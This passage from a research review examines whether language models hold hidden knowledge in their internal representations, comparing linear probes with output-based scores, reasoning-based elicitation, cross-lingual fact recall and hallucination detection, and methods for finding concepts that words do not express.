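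The 9% figure needs another control. The added answer is the only candidate the model did not write, and it comes from a database with tidy names. A probe that favoured tidy names would rank it first even if it was wrong. Adding a wrong name from the same database would test for this. On the other hand, the right answers in the probe's training data were all the model's own first choices, so a probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers would have given low ranks to answers the model never wrote.

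Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge is already present in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from given premises. It answered yes to all 1,200, although half were invalid. A probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. So did a simple difference between two output scores, with an AUC of 0.887:

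margin = z(YES) − z(NO)

The margin was always positive, so the model always said yes, but the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues required a margin of about 2.93 for a yes, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Including four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

This explains Qwen's answers well, but not Gekhman and colleagues' results. K depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change it. P(True) is also very similar to the margin, since it compares two possible replies. The relevant figure is the probe's advantage over the margin, which was 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Gekhman and colleagues found much larger gaps in models of about that size. The task may account for the difference, since premises contain everything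 needed to judge a conclusion, while a question about a bus requires the model to recall a fact.

Villuri and colleagues' text-only controls are a more serious challenge. When they removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, because some of the invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. *Inside-Out* has no comparable control. Researchers could add one by training a classifier on the answers without the questions.

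A small gap can remain after such controls. In another task, Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid, and the proposed positions alone gave no clue to the answer. For short paths, the probe reached an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin. For longer paths, both were close to chance.

Researchers can also check whether a probe's accuracy depends on which model's representations it uses. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's representations mostly did about as well as probes on the model's own. The three models tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions were hard. Where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on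 a model's own representations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics.

K removes the effect of question difficulty because it compares answers to the same question. But several models can rate the same answer as plausible. If a probe on Llama's representations ranked the candidate answers as accurately as a probe on Gemma's, the result would be little evidence of knowledge specific to Gemma.

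### Prompts that bring the knowledge out

By definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if no external score does as well as the internal one. Testing three external scores can't establish this, because a different prompt might bring the knowledge out.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. It *knows* the fact if it can also answer four questions without the passage. These ask about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each direction.

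GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Across the study, reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often elicit knowledge that seems accessible only from a model's internals.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, though. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but knows it only if it succeeds on all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if all of them were equally hard. The passage may also help a model guess.

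*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off, with up to 100 attempts per question. All three models found right answers to more questions with reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the share of questions with a right answer nearly doubled on one of the two tests. Even meaningless reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one test, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on the other, up from 45.7%.

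In the 2025 study, the models had to reply with only a name. If they had reasoned first, they might have given some of the right answers that they never wrote in 1,000 attempts. The result would still be a useful finding about direct answers, but the knowledge behind those answers would not be hidden in the strict sense.

### Is the truth encoded equally well in every language?

*Inside-Out* used only English, so it doesn't show whether a model that answers wrongly in Arabic still represents the right answer. *Fair Fact-Checking* addresses this question with 1,500 claims in eight languages and eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. It compares a probe with the model's own verdict, scored by the difference between the logits for true and false:

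| | Average AUC outside English | Shortfall from English |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Probe | 0.910 | 0.026 |

Missing information and weaker use of available information contribute similar amounts to the gap. The probe's shortfall of 0.026 reflects information that the probe could not recover outside English. The rest, about 0.02, reflects information that the models encode but use less well than they do in English.

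These figures also imply that the probe beat the verdict by about 0.066 in English. Most of its 0.087 advantage in the other languages is therefore unrelated to language, and part of it may come from the probe's training.

An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers rotated and shifted each language's representations to fit the English ones, then let the model continue from there. In Llama-3B, this raised the AUC of the model's verdicts in Arabic from 0.523, close to chance, to 0.841, compared with 0.857 in English. A Procrustes rotation is unlikely to have supplied the right verdicts itself, so the later layers probably used information already in the representations.

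But the correction may do more than remove a language barrier. Mistral-7B's AUC in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, well above its English score of 0.834. The researchers used labelled claims to choose which layers to correct, and a similar adjustment might have improved the English verdicts too.

### Signs of a wrong answer in English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested whether the internal signs of a hallucination, a confident but false answer, are the same in two languages. They asked six models 772 questions in English and Arabic and had GPT-4o label the answers. They then trained a small network to detect the false ones. Its inputs describe how much the representations and attention patterns change from layer to layer, along with the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test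 language:

| Model | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

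Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer in most models, though less well than within one language. The results vary more between models than this conclusion suggests. Phi-4-mini's detector worked almost as well across languages as within one. In SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, the detector did worse than chance in both directions. Aya's detector transferred well from English to Arabic but poorly from Arabic to English.

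Probes may transfer more easily when the languages are mixed in the same text. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained truthfulness probes on Hindi or English and tested them on Hinglish, which mixes the two. AUCs ranged from 0.876 to 0.991. But Hinglish shares words with both training languages, so this is a much easier test than transfer from English to Arabic.

Even perfect transfer would not show that a model has the right answer. The detector in *CrossHallu* measures how the model's internal activity changes, not which company or person that activity represents. A model could show the same signs of uncertainty in two languages without having the answer in either. Gekhman and colleagues point out that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one.

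### Recovering facts by asking in other languages

If a fact is missing from a model's answer in one language, the simplest check is to ask in another. Any improvement might come from the extra attempts, however, so the comparison needs an equal number of attempts in the original language. Diskind and colleagues made this comparison with facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested:

| Attempts | Majority answer correct | At least one answer correct |
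|---|---|---|
| 13 in the language of the question | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| One in each of 13 languages | 72.3% | 86.3% |

A single direct answer was correct 54.6% of the time. Asking in other languages therefore recovers facts that repeating the question doesn't. The right-hand column includes lucky guesses, and answers from 13 languages probably vary more, so they have more chances to be right by accident. The majority figures are more reliable, and the difference between them is just as large.

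These facts are not hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because the model outputs them in some language. A cross-lingual version of their test should therefore count the output probabilities for the translated questions as external scores. A probe on a model's Arabic representations would show hidden knowledge only if it also beat the model's answers in English, Hindi and the other languages.

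A model may sometimes not recognise a name. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* reports an experiment with Gemini 2.0 models on ECLeKTic, the test of facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Keeping names in their original language within the translated questions removed 60% to 70% of the loss in accuracy. The models had the facts but often could not retrieve them from the translated spelling of a name, so this problem arises when the model reads the question rather than when it writes the answer.

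In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used such differences to find the parts of a model that recall a fact. They studied two models that divide each layer's feed-forward network into 128 small networks, called *experts*, and use only a few for each token. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 156 of ECLeKTic's 383 questions correctly in some of the 12 languages but not others, and only 6 correctly in all 12.

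For each fact, the researchers looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it didn't. They then switched off these experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked again. In more than 40% of cases, the model no longer answered correctly. This is causal evidence that recalling a fact in several languages can depend on the same few experts, and that the model fails to use them in other languages. But the model still answered correctly in the remaining cases, so it often has other ways to recall the fact.

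### Why capacity is not evidence

Arguments for the second version of the claim, that models hold content no word expresses, often start by comparing sizes. A representation in Llama-2-7B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂(32,000), or about 15 bits. The representation therefore has more than 4,000 times the capacity of the token.

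But capacity doesn't depend on what a representation contains. An untrained model with random weights has the same 65,536 bits. A scan of a printed page takes far more memory than the text on it, mostly because it records the texture of the paper and the exact shapes of the letters. Even the useful part of a representation includes mundane information such as the language, the position in the sentence and the grammar of what comes next.

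A single token is also the wrong comparison, because models write many of them. A paragraph of 200 tokens can carry up to about 3,000 bits. The output step produces even more, namely the 32,000 scores z = U · norm(h), where h is the final representation. If the columns of U are linearly independent, anyone who has U and the scores can calculate the representation again:

norm(h) = (Uᵀ · U)⁻¹ · Uᵀ · z

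In principle, then, the rescaled final representation contains nothing that the full set of output scores lacks. Anyone who claims that a model has hidden content therefore has to specify what a limited method can extract. Villuri and colleagues do this by defining what a model knows as what a linear classifier can predict from its representations. The question is then whether a particular method can extract particular content, rather than how much information is present, and experiments can answer it.

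### Words that are not in the token vocabulary

Models represent units that their vocabulary lacks. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to assemble the word's meaning itself.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) investigated how this happens in the same model in *From Tokens to Words*. They first compared real words with nonsense words made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 89% accuracy from the representation of the last piece in layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last piece, so the model mostly seems to recognise a word once it is complete.

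To find out whether the last piece represents the whole word, they used a form of patching:

1. Run the model on a text that contains a word of several tokens, such as "unhappiness".
2. Save the representation of the word's last token at some layer.
3. Insert it as a single input into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice.
4. Check whether the model writes all the tokens of "unhappiness".

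The model repeated 64% of such words correctly when the representation came from layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% when success with a representation from any layer counted. It had never received these representations as input during training. Kaplan and colleagues also added some of them to the vocabulary as new entries, without changing the model's parameters, and the model could take the new entries as input and produce them as output.

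The remaining 22.6% of the words could not be recovered from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner vocabulary may not include them. But the model may instead spread a word's meaning over several positions, or represent it in a form from which it can't reproduce the spelling. If inserting the representation of a rare bird's name made the model write "small songbird", the test would count that as a failure, even though much of the concept had been preserved.

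This work shows that a model can hold content that no single token expresses. It doesn't show content beyond words, because "unhappiness" and "northeastern" are ordinary English words. Lexical gaps don't show it either, since a Korean emotion with no one-word English equivalent still has a Korean name and can be described in English. The strong version of the claim requires content that no word or phrase in any language conveys.

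### Tests for content beyond words

Most methods used with translation tasks could hardly detect such content, because they score a representation by the words it yields. The logit lens returns tokens, and patching between translation prompts succeeds if the model writes an expected word. The search for translation failures compares the middle layers with word lists, and K ranks prewritten answers. In all these tests, a concept without a name would look the same as a missing concept or a failed experiment.

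Dumas and colleagues had a model write definitions from a patched representation, which is less restrictive because it allows phrases. But they scored the definitions by their similarity to dictionary definitions, which exist only for concepts with names. Sparse autoencoders can find a feature that no word describes, but researchers may then give it the nearest familiar name or discard it as uninterpretable.

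Another approach is to give the model a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. They add each new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. One of their words controls the length of a model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied.

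People can already describe both of these concepts in English, so the examples show that the method works, but not that models have inexpressible concepts. A stricter experiment would start with a feature that affects a model's behaviour but has no satisfactory label, and train a new word to produce the same effect. Researchers would then search for an English description that works as well in the same prompts, and try the best candidates in other languages too. If a description matched the new word on prompts not used in training, ordinary language would be enough to express the concept.

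If no description worked as well as the new word, the result would still be ambiguous. The search might have missed a good description. Training can also adjust thousands of numbers in the new word's embedding, while a description has to use existing tokens, so the new word might control the behaviour more precisely without expressing a concept that existing words can't. To rule out this second possibility, researchers would need to show that the new word also works in tasks it was not trained for, as a word for a real concept should.
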